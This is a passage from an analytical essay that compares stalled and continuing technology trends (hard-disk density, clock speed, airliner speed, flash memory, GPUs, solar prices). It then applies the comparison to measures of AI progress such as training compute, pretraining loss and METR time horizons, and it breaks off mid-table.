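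Disk makers still had a reason to increase density despite flash. Disks survive where customers need vast amounts of cheap storage, and those customers care most about cost per terabyte. In *AI Driven Mass-Storage Evolution*, Seagate engineers El Batal and Prohofsky (2025) put the cost of a terabyte on disk at a sixth to a ninth of its cost on flash. Western Digital (2026) gives a similar range. Both companies have an interest in the comparison, but cloud companies buy on cost and still keep most of their data on disks.

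The last two years also suggest that weak demand isn't holding density back. Data centres want more storage than the makers can supply, partly because of AI. Western Digital's average price per terabyte rose 28% in a year, according to Wallstreetcn's account of the company's October 2026 earnings call. Western Digital and Seagate both say they will meet demand by raising density rather than building more drives. Higher density lets them sell more terabytes from the same factories, so any delay in raising it costs them money.

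The physical limit and the difficulty of HAMR therefore explain most of the stall. Lower revenue and weaker competition may have lengthened it, but it is hard to say by how much.

### Whether growth has resumed

Drive makers now usually publish the capacity of each disk but not its areal density, though capacity gives a fair estimate of density. The 2.4-terabyte disks in Seagate's 24-terabyte drives correspond to about 1.2 terabits per square inch. Tom's Hardware's *60TB hard drives arriving in 2028 according to industry roadmap* describes a roadmap in which 40-terabyte drives, with 4 terabytes per disk, correspond to 2 terabits per square inch. Each terabyte per disk therefore represents about half a terabit per square inch.

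| Drive | Status in late 2026 | Terabytes per disk | Approximate density (terabits per square inch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 44 TB, HAMR | In volume production | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Western Digital, 40 TB, ePMR and overlapping tracks | In volume production | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Toshiba, 34 TB, microwaves and overlapping tracks | Samples since March | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Seagate, HAMR | Laboratory | 7 | 3.5 |

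Record areal density stalled between 2014 and 2023, rising only from 1 terabit per square inch to about 1.2, or 2% a year. Growth then resumed at about 22% a year, roughly half the rate before the stall, and the record reached about 2.2 terabits per square inch in 2026.

HAMR is also becoming competitive at scale. StorageReview's *Seagate Exos M 30TB Review* describes the first widely sold generation, which stored 3 terabytes on each of ten disks. Seagate (2026) announced in March that it was shipping the 44-terabyte generation in volume to two large cloud companies, and that most of the world's largest cloud storage providers had approved its HAMR drives. By July, HAMR drives made up 40% of the capacity Seagate shipped to data centres, according to 华商网's *希捷HAMR产能已卖到2028年* (2026).

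The other makers are behind. Western Digital expects to finish testing its first HAMR drives with two cloud customers in early 2027 and to ship them in volume by mid-year. Its 40-terabyte conventional drives should account for half of its data-centre shipments by the first quarter of 2027. The industry as a whole has begun switching to HAMR but is far from finished.

Areal density may grow more slowly over the next few years than it has recently. Seagate had planned to sell 50-terabyte drives by 2026, according to the Computer History Museum. Shilov (2026), in *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027*, reports that customer tests are now planned for 2027, and Seagate plans to ship the drives in 2028. Moving from 4 terabytes per disk in 2026 to 5 in 2028 would be growth of only 12% a year. The industry roadmap had called for 60-terabyte drives by 2028.

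Laboratory results point to a similar rate. El Batal and Prohofsky show that products follow demonstrations by about five years, and Seagate had demonstrated 6.5 terabytes per disk by September 2025. If that density reaches the market in 2030, growth from today's 4.4 terabytes per disk will average about 10% a year. Seagate's managers are more optimistic. They said on the October 2026 earnings call, as reported by Wallstreetcn, that the move to 5 terabytes is going better than expected and that 6 should follow fairly quickly.

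Western Digital has promised 100-terabyte drives by 2029 and cites an industry projection of about 20% annual growth in density. Its plan relies partly on a more compact laser that would make room for 14 disks in each drive. Each disk would still have to hold just over 7 terabytes, slightly more than Seagate's best laboratory result and about twice what Western Digital sells now. Earlier target dates have been missed, so there is good reason to expect the 2029 date to slip.

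Even if density grew by only 20% a year, HAMR would need a successor before long. At that rate, density would reach Seagate's goal for HAMR of 10 terabytes per disk, or about 5 terabits per square inch, in about 2031. Heads already fly only about 2 nanometres above the disk, and Seagate says that even smaller grains would lose some of their magnetism and resistance to flipping. The most likely next step is a patterned disk, which nobody yet knows how to make cheaply.

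## What separates the stalled trends from those that continued

Hard disk density barely increased while flash memory, the main rival to hard disks, kept getting denser and cheaper. Similarly, processors nearly stopped gaining clock frequency but kept gaining total throughput, and airliners stopped getting faster but burned less fuel per seat. These pairs make a fairer comparison than unrelated trends because the engineers, the customers and often the companies were the same. The price of solar modules adds a case from another industry.

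### Four trends that continued

Throughput is the total number of operations a chip completes per second, across all programs and threads. It has grown fastest in graphics chips (GPUs), which apply the same instruction to many pieces of data at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fitted trends to the data-centre chips NVIDIA released between 2007 and 2025. For the best chip of each year, throughput on 16-bit numbers grew 69% a year, or about 12,000-fold over the period.

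Part of that growth came from changing the task. NVIDIA's chips had no 16-bit hardware until 2016, so the earlier figures are for 32-bit numbers, which take more work. Since 2017 the figures have come from Tensor Cores, specialised circuits that multiply and add small grids of numbers. The figures are also theoretical peaks, which real programs seldom reach. For 32-bit arithmetic on a wider range of chips, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives a growth rate of 35% a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years. That is still slightly faster than clock frequency's long-run growth before 2004.

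Ordinary processors gained throughput by adding cores. From Intel's single-core Pentium 4 of 2004 to AMD's 192-core EPYC 9965, launched in 2024, the number of cores grew 30% a year, the same rate at which clock frequency had grown until 2004.

Fuel burn has improved much more slowly. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, new jets became about twice as fuel-efficient per seat between 1960 and 2010, but they improved substantially in only two of those five decades. Measuring from 1960 also makes jets' progress look greater because it leaves out earlier piston-engined airliners. Transport & Environment's *Fuel efficiency of commercial aircraft* found that the last of these used about as little fuel per seat as the average jet decades later.

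Hameed and Rutherford (2025), in *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft*, measured the fuel new jets burn to carry a tonne of payload one kilometre. It fell 43% between 1970 and 2024, or about 1% a year. Each new generation burned about 15% less than the one it replaced, so the total fall equals about three and a half generations, or one every 15 years. The average has not fallen since 2020. Apart from the long-delayed 777X, Boeing plans no new type until the mid-2030s, and Airbus does not plan to replace its best-selling A320neo family until after 2035. If those plans hold, this trend may stall too.

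Flash memory stores data as electric charge trapped in tiny cells. According to imec, makers raised its density for two decades by shrinking flat cells, until at about 15 nanometres the cells became unreliable and disturbed their neighbours. Makers then turned the rows of cells on end to form vertical columns. They went back to features of 30–50 nanometres and gained density by adding layers, according to the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering. The first stacked chips, around 2014, had 24 layers, and TechInsights' *NAND Technology Roadmap* (2026) describes a Samsung chip with 286. By 2021 flash chips could hold more than 10 gigabits per square millimetre, or about 6.5 terabits per square inch, three times the density of the best hard disks on sale in 2026.

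Solar module prices follow Swanson's law, under which the price falls about 20% each time total shipments double. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) tracks the price of panels, excluding installation, back to 1975. Prices have recently fallen at a rate of roughly 75% a decade, which takes about six doublings, or one every 19 months. If shipments doubled only every three years, prices would fall 7% a year under the same law, instead of 13%. The trend therefore depends on the market continuing to grow very fast.

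Buyers care more about the cost of the electricity. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) puts the cost from new large solar plants at $408 per megawatt-hour in 2010 and $44 in 2025, an 89% fall. But the cost was already $43 in 2023, and module prices rose by 5–14% in early 2026. Two flat years are too few to call a stall, particularly as the cost stopped falling in 2025 mainly because financing became more expensive in China.

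### Six explanations compared

The trends that continued also faced physical limits, so such limits alone don't distinguish them from the trends that stalled. Flat flash cells reached a limit at 15 nanometres, and GPUs use the same kind of transistor whose heat stopped clock frequency from rising. Heninger's AI Impacts list of possible causes of plateaus also includes exhausting a basic design, the kind of design that the innovation scholar Devendra Sahal called a "technological guidepost".

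The table tests six explanations, several of which overlap with Heninger's. "Yes" means that the condition was present, whether or not the trend stalled.

| Trend | Gains cost ever more power, fuel or chip area | Buyers had another way | No substitute competitive at scale | Few independent levers | Money or suppliers fell away | Law or harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stalled or slowed* | | | | | | |
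| Clock frequency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Single-thread performance | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Airliner cruise speed | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Disk areal density | No | Partly | Until 2024 | Yes | Partly | No |
| *Continued* | | | | | | |
| Chip throughput | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Fuel burn per seat | No | No | Since 2020 | Partly | Partly | No |
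| Flash density | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Solar module price | No | No | No | No | Since 2023 | No |

### Gains that cost more each time

For three of the four stalled measures, each further gain took disproportionately more power, chip area or fuel. To run a circuit faster, designers have to raise its voltage $V$ roughly in proportion to its frequency $f$. Power is proportional to $V^2 f$, so it grows with about the cube of the frequency, and a 10% faster clock takes about 33% more power. Adding 10% more cores takes only about 10% more power. Doubling the performance of a single core takes about 4.5 times the area. Concorde flew 2.6 times as fast as an A320 and burned 4.8 times as much fuel per seat.

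GPU throughput grew mainly because each watt did more work. Del Sozzo and colleagues' yearly growth factors for the best chips multiply together neatly:

$$\underbrace{1.687}_{\text{throughput}} \approx \underbrace{1.554}_{\text{throughput per watt}} \times \underbrace{1.086}_{\text{power}}.$$

Efficiency accounted for about five-sixths of the growth on a logarithmic scale. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) reports that a trillion 16-bit operations used 14.14 joules on NVIDIA's main datacentre chip of 2016 and 0.44 joules on that of 2024.

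Power per chip still rose, from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025, far above the 130 watts that the National Research Council gave as the limit for cooling a processor with air. Customers paid for better cooling because the chips did much more work with the extra power. The heat limit that stopped clock frequency from rising was therefore partly economic. Engineers could have cooled a hotter Pentium 4, but buyers would have gained little performance for the added cost.

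Disk density does not fit this explanation. Packing bits more tightly makes each stored byte cheaper without using more power. Density stalled because drives couldn't write to grains that were both smaller and stable enough to keep their data, whatever customers would have paid.

The comparison is also slightly biased, because two of the continuing trends are falls in fuel use and in price, so progress on them saves something scarce by definition.

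### What buyers were paying for

A narrow measure can stall because customers can get what they want another way. People who bought processors with faster clocks wanted their work done sooner, and chips that had more cores or did more work per cycle could provide much of that speedup.

NVIDIA's chips are a cleaner example because no physical limit was involved. Their throughput on 64-bit numbers, which scientists use for precise simulations, had been growing about 41% a year but peaked in 2022 and then fell. AI doesn't need such precision, so NVIDIA gave the space on its chips to 16-bit and smaller formats. AMD made a different choice, and in 2025 its best chip was about 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's on 64-bit numbers.

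Flash memory had the same kind of stall. Its smallest features stopped shrinking at 15 nanometres and then became larger. Few buyers noticed, because they were paying for storage and the price per bit kept falling.

Airliners fit this pattern less well, because a passenger in a hurry had no other quick way across the Atlantic. Airlines gave up speed in return for cheaper seats, which is a different service. Buyers of disk drives could get more capacity from extra disks, but only until the drive had no room for more, and drive makers wanted higher density throughout.

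Trends in broad measures seem to last longer, but forecasters can easily misuse this explanation by changing the measure after a prediction fails. A forecaster whose prediction of clock frequency has failed can switch to throughput, and then to cost per operation if throughput fails as well. A forecast is a real test only if the forecaster chooses the measure before knowing the result.

### Substitutes that reused what existed

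All four stalled trends lacked a substitute that was competitive at scale when further improvement required one. That alone is close to restating that they stalled, so a more useful question is why some substitutes became competitive at scale quickly.

The successful substitutes reused most of the existing technology. A two-core processor was essentially two copies of a working circuit, made in the same factory. The Airbus A320neo and Boeing 737 MAX put new engines on older airframes. Solar modules hardly needed a substitute, because ordinary silicon panels kept getting cheaper. Many people expected thin-film panels to replace them, but thin-film never gained more than a small share of the market.

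Stacked flash was a bigger change, and it worked only because makers found a cheap way to add layers. Suppose a wafer costs $B$ to process before it has any memory cells, and each layer of cells adds $c$. With $n$ layers, the cost per layer is

$$\frac{B + nc}{n} = \frac{B}{n} + c.$$

The cost per layer can't fall below $c$, however many layers there are. If $B$ is 100 and $c$ is 80, stacking soon stops helping. If $c$ is 2 instead, the cost per layer falls from 102 with one layer to about 6 with 24. As imec explains, stacking ordinary flat memory would have needed so many extra steps that $c$ would have been too high. Instead, makers deposit the whole stack and etch holes down through it, so one round of patterning serves every layer.

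Semiconductor Engineering's *What's Next For NAND?* reported in 2016 that stacked flash was harder to make than expected and was taking longer to enter the mainstream. Its cells were also larger than those of flat chips. Features of 40 nanometres instead of 15 take up about seven times the area, so a stacked chip needed at least seven layers to match the density of a flat one.

The substitutes that failed or came late, such as superconducting processors and heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), needed many new parts that all had to work together before anyone could sell the product.

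### Levers, and parts that must change together

A trend can continue after one method of improvement stops working if there are other, independent methods. Sandisk's *NAND Scaling Explained* lists four for flash memory: adding layers, packing the columns closer together, storing more bits in each cell, and rearranging the circuits that control the memory. Storing more bits per cell already brings smaller gains. A cell that holds $b$ bits must distinguish $2^b$ levels of charge, so going from three bits to four adds a third to the capacity but doubles the levels from 8 to 16. The other methods can make up for this. Samsung, for example, will make its next generation of flash by bonding separately made wafers.

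Solar electricity can also get cheaper in several ways. Between 2010 and 2025, module prices fell, yearly running costs fell 55%, and plants' output rose from 15% to 16.5% of their theoretical maximum. Jet fuel savings have depended more on one source. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Trends in Fuel Efficiency, Selected Passenger Jet Planes* attributes about 70% of them to engines and 25% to aerodynamics. Chip designers could raise clock frequency with faster gates or shorter cycles, but both produced heat, so the same limit stopped both.

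In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, James McNerney, Doyne Farmer, Sid Redner and Jessika Trancik propose a model of why such dependence slows progress. Each part of a technology has a cost, and changing one part changes $d$ costs, including its own. At each attempt, an engineer picks a part at random, and those $d$ costs take new random values. The engineer keeps the change only if the sum of the $d$ costs falls.

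Take a part that affects no others, so $d$ is 1, and let its cost $c$ be a fraction of the highest possible cost. If new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, an attempt succeeds with probability $c$. A successful attempt cuts the cost by half on average, so

$$\frac{dc}{dt} \approx -\frac{c}{2} \times c = -\frac{c^2}{2},$$

where $t$ counts attempts. The cost then falls roughly as $1/t$, and each halving takes as many attempts as all the earlier ones combined.

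Progress is much slower when parts depend on each other. Suppose three linked parts have each come down to a tenth of their highest cost, so they total 0.3. The chance that three random new costs add up to less than that is

$$\frac{0.3^3}{3!} = 0.0045,$$

or one in 222. An independent part at the same stage would have a one-in-ten chance. In general, after many attempts,

$$c \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d^*)},$$

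where $\gamma$ measures how hard it is to improve a single part and $d^*$ is the complexity of the whole design. Halving the cost takes $2^{\gamma d^*}$ times as many attempts. If $\gamma$ is 1, that is twice as many for a design with $d^* = 1$ and 16 times as many with $d^* = 4$.

In real designs some parts have more connections than others. Engineers can improve a part by changing it directly or by changing another part that affects it, and its pace depends on whichever route disturbs the fewest parts. The part whose easiest route is the hardest improves most slowly. As the rest get cheaper, it comes to dominate the total cost, so it sets the pace for the whole design:

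$$d^* = \max_i \left(\min_{j \text{ affecting } i} d_j\right).$$

If $\gamma d^*$ is 3, costs fall by about 20% with each doubling of attempts. Solar module costs follow the same curve, if shipments are a fair proxy for attempts.

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) extends this work from cost to performance and adds the exchange of ideas between science and technology. In *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, Basnet and Magee (2016) tested the prediction on 27 technologies, which improved by 3% to 65% a year. They counted six words that tend to signal conflicts between parts, such as "prevent" and "overcome", in the 100 most-cited patents for each technology. Aircraft had the highest count. Technologies with fewer of these words generally improved faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the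 word count was 0.56, and it stayed between 0.41 and 0.81 in 20 random subsets.

A correlation of 0.56 leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained, and counting words is a crude way to measure a design. But Basnet and Magee give a plausible engineering reason for the result, which they take from Daniel Whitney. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can isolate one part from another. Machines that handle a lot of power, such as aircraft, produce side effects nearly as powerful as the intended effects, and weight limits force single parts to do several jobs. By 2004 processors had lost some of their advantage, because all the circuits on a chip had to share one heat limit.

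The model explains slow progress better than a stall. It has no physical lower limit on cost, so costs keep falling forever, though more and more slowly. McNerney and his colleagues also assume that engineers try changes at random, learn nothing from earlier attempts and never rearrange the design, but stacked flash succeeded because engineers did rearrange it. The model also applies only to measures that add up across the parts, as costs do. Clock frequency doesn't, because it depends on the slowest chain of gates.

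### Money, competitors and law

A loss of competition doesn't explain why cruise speed stalled. In Hameed and Rutherford's data, the number of companies making commercial jets grew from two in the early 1960s to 11 in the late 1990s, but airliners got no faster. Competition doesn't track fuel burn closely either. Fuel burn fell 0.2% a year in the late 1990s, with 11 makers and 32 new types, and 3.5% a year in the late 2010s, with eight makers and 17 new types. Over the eleven five-year periods since 1970, the correlation between the number of makers and the change in fuel burn is about −0.3, which could easily be chance.

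Many companies competed to make flash memory and solar panels. According to the industry site SemiWiki, four groups of companies were developing stacked flash as the flat kind neared its limit. TechInsights (2019) lists six large flash makers, the biggest of which, Samsung, had 36% of the market. In solar, PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* describes a price war between the major Chinese manufacturers. But NVIDIA sells over 90% of datacentre GPUs, and the GPU trend is the fastest-growing of the eight. A company with few rivals can evidently keep improving its products quickly if customers will pay for each new generation.

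Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) is the clearest case that a lack of demand or investment can't explain. Customers wanted denser disks and companies spent heavily on the technology, yet it arrived about twelve years later than needed to sustain the trend.

Low investment can also be an effect of a slowdown, since companies invest less when progress becomes harder or less profitable. Investment in clean-technology factories, for example, has roughly halved since 2023, after years of falling solar prices. Suppliers can also hold back a revival. *The Future of Aviation* (Lesiv and Maini, 2023) recounts that Rolls-Royce left Boom Supersonic's airliner project in 2022 and that every other prominent engine maker declined to replace it. Those decisions came six decades after airliners stopped getting faster, so they can't have caused the stall.

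Law and harm to others matter in only one of the eight cases, airliner cruise speed. Even there, the ban on supersonic flight doesn't explain why airlines turned down a faster subsonic jet.

### How little eight cases can prove

This comparison covers only eight trends, which were chosen for whether they stalled or continued rather than at random. The stalls in clock frequency and single-thread performance also share a cause, the end of Dennard scaling, so they are closer to one case than two.

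A simple calculation shows how easily chance could produce a pattern. Suppose an explanation has nothing to do with stalls and applies to four of the eight trends at random. There are 70 ways to choose four from eight, so it has a one-in-70 chance of picking out exactly the four that stalled. With six such explanations, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - \left(\frac{69}{70}\right)^6 \approx 8\%.$$

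If the two processor trends count as one, the chance rises to 16%.

The true risk is higher because people devised these explanations after they knew the outcomes. Entries such as "partly" leave room for judgment, and someone who knows that a trend stalled is more likely to judge that it had few levers. Nobody has a complete list of a technology's levers. Thompson and Best, for example, underestimated how much perpendicular recording would add to disk density.

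### What forecasters could have known

The easiest warning to see was that each gain required more power than the last. Aerodynamicists understood wave drag before the first jet airliners flew, and Gelsinger calculated in 2001 that processors were heading for impossible levels of power. Neither warning depended on guesses about future inventions. Such warnings show where a trend will start to need much more power, though they can't rule out a more efficient way to continue it.

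A forecaster could also have checked how narrow the measure was. In 2000 it was already clear that a computer could do more work without a faster clock, and that an airline could offer a better deal without a faster plane. The dependence between parts was partly visible too, since patents record many of the conflicts that Basnet and Magee counted, and anyone could list what a drive maker would have to replace to sell HAMR.

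Loss of funding and new laws are harder to foresee. The FAA proposed its ban on supersonic flight in 1970, three years before it took effect, but Concorde's builders had committed to the project in 1962. Disk makers merged only when growth in density was close to its limit.

When a substitute will become competitive at scale matters most, and even specialists have predicted it both too early and too late. Seagate began selling HAMR drives in volume about four years later than it had promised. In April 2019 a writer at TechInsights found it hard to believe that flash would pass 200 layers within three years, but Micron was shipping 232-layer chips by the summer of 2022.

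## Which of these features AI progress shares

Researchers track AI progress with several measures that differ as much as clock frequency and total throughput do. A forecaster who plots only one can see a stall in years when another measure is rising fast.

### Four measures of AI progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is an input, so it can grow without the model getting better. In an analysis based on figures from mid-2025, Epoch AI expected that leading developers could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another year or two.

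Pretraining loss measures the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the correct tokens probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$, its loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i.$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a better model has a lower loss. Some researchers report perplexity instead, which is $e^L$ for a loss of $L$.

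After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that succeeded. The finished model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates this using a set of tasks, mostly in software. In March 2025, it originally estimated that time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for the newest models in a later update. That is roughly tenfold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold.

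Customers pay for the useful work that AI does, but nobody has a long and consistent record of it.

| Measure | Closest counterpart | Recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chip throughput, though as an input | Up about fivefold a year in 2025 |
| Pretraining loss | Clock frequency | Nearly flat at OpenAI for almost three years, then falling fast |
| Time horizon | Single-thread performance | Doubling every 3.5 to 7 months |
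| Useful work done | Total throughput | No consistent record |

Pretraining loss has behaved most like clock frequency, stalling while models kept improving by other means. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models (models that have only been through pretraining) back to GPT-3.5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's finished models improved greatly over the same period, mostly through reinforcement learning and through writing out their reasoning before answering.

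One commenter discussing the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecasting model thought time horizon might be closer to clock speed than to the number of transistors on a chip. If that is right, time horizon could stall while AI kept getting more useful. Single-thread performance is probably a better match than clock speed. METR counts only tasks that people can't easily split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as a one-hour task. Time horizon therefore leaves out the benefit to customers of running many copies of a model at once. But it is broader than clock speed, because it can rise through better pretraining, better reinforcement learning or longer reasoning.

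The time horizon of models that answer without writing out any reasoning matches single-thread performance even more closely. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured it on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 had even odds of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes, and the time horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. Like single-thread performance, this narrower measure has grown more slowly than overall performance.

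### An S-curve fitted too early

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that growth in time horizon had already passed its turning point. They fitted a logistic S-curve to METR's estimates for 15 leading models released between 2019 and November 2025. The best fit put the turning point at 6 June 2025. The S-curve typically differed from METR's estimates by about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential curve.

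That comparison favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, so the few newest models, with horizons of an hour or more, largely determined its shape. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a 10% error the same weight for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable and present theirs as a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

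Later models soon exceeded the curve. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed turning point with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the bottom of that range is above the ceiling. METR had also enlarged its set of tasks, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable.

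METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. Yet the title changed from a question to a statement in the version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* still puts the turning point in the past, and also calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which time horizon is the product of two S-curves:

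$$h = \gamma_1\, b\,(1 + \gamma_2\, r).$$

Here $h$ is time horizon, $b$ is the ability of the base model, $r$ is the contribution of reasoning, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants. They estimated that $b$ had passed its turning point in November 2024 and that $r$ would pass its own in June 2026. OpenAI's loss figures partly support this, since its base models had nearly stopped improving. But loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, so the plateau was temporary.

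### How well time horizon can show a bend

METR does not fit an S-curve in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and without one the ceiling is very hard to estimate. It also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its test set contains few tasks that long. A real slowdown beyond that point would therefore be hard to see.

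Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models in October. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian found that this is nearly true for most lengths, but that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

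They don't dispute that time horizon has grown exponentially. If anything, the flat region means that METR's chart exaggerated progress while models were passing through that region, but not since. But nobody knows whether tasks much longer than 30 hours will get harder at the same rate. Even if underlying progress continued at the same pace, the trend would speed up if there were a similar flat region among long tasks and slow down if there were a steep one.

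The growth rate seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, including failed attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the normal difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

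In November METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

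### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

The clearest recent change in the pace of AI progress is an acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

Part of this may be catching up. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and that once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power within a few months. Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who relays Ord's suggestion, doubts it but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text.

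Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December, which reports that two indices combining many benchmarks show no change matching the one in loss. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as written reasoning, and that progress on this could have kept the indices rising while loss was flat. Techkoll adds that the fall in loss sped up fourfold to tenfold, depending on how researchers fit the trend, and that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, though less clearly. Anthropic's loss hadn't flattened beforehand, which supports gw's view that OpenAI was making up lost ground.

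So pretraining loss did stall at OpenAI, much as disk density did, and then recovered. Nothing comparable has happened to the broader measures.

### What each gain costs in power, memory and money

Gains from pretraining get steadily more expensive, as gains in clock frequency and cruise speed did. When developers scale up a model and its data together, loss falls roughly as a small power of compute:

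$$L \propto C^{-b}.$$

In early measurements, $b$ was about 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million ($2^{20}$) times the compute.

Time horizon looks much easier to improve than processor clock frequency, which took about eight times the power to double. If compute grew fivefold a year while the horizon grew 3.3-fold, each doubling of the horizon took about 2.5 times the compute. At the horizon's recent growth rate of tenfold a year, each doubling took only 1.6 times the compute. These figures overstate the effect of compute, because some of the improvement came from better algorithms.

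Power is still a serious constraint. By the estimates of Del Sozzo and colleagues, NVIDIA's best chips do about 1.55 times as much work per watt each year. If training compute grows fivefold, the power supply has to grow by

$$\frac{5}{1.55} \approx 3.2$$

times a year, unless developers train for longer or move chips over from other uses. Epoch AI puts the power demand of Colossus, a data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 300 megawatts in 2025. Two years of growth at that rate would bring it to about 3 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations.

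AI developers also compete for memory chips. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of available capacity, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). AI developers have outbid phone makers so far, but memory makers can't expand capacity as fast as AI developers can place orders.

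Much of the money spent on AI is borrowed. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that share prices depend on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

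### Why bigger projects take longer

Epoch AI argues that compute growth will slow even if investors stay willing to pay. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A data centre takes one to two years to build, a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three years, and a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using the result.

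Investors are unlikely to bet a trillion dollars on a single step, so they will probably spend in stages and check the returns after each one. As the stages get longer, growth slows. OpenAI had over $15 billion of computing equipment in 2025, and the value of that equipment was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars in about 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expects it to reach that level in 2035.

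That would cut growth to about 1.55-fold a year, a little over half the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale, which would be a marked slowdown but not a stall. Epoch AI also lists ways to shorten the wait. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, and a company can apply for permits before it has raised the money. The delay also affects training less at first, because developers can devote more of their existing chips to training.

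### Demand for longer time horizons

AI customers have alternatives to a longer time horizon, just as chip buyers could use extra cores instead of a faster clock. Customers can divide a project into short tasks, run many copies of a model at once, or leave the planning to a person. If those methods are good enough for most work, time horizon could level off without many customers objecting.

Use of AI is still growing quickly. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), up from over 800 million in October 2025. This growth doesn't show how much people would pay for a more capable model, since someone who wants a recipe gains little from a model that can do 12 hours of programming.

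AI developers benefit directly from better models because they use them to write code and run experiments, whereas Boeing didn't need a faster airliner to design its next one. The companies that decide whether to fund the next AI model are also among its most demanding customers.

### Reinforcement learning as a substitute

When OpenAI's loss flattened, it already had another way to improve its models. It released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning and write out long chains of steps before answering. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets pretraining loss beside AECI, a capability index, for several OpenAI models:

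| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
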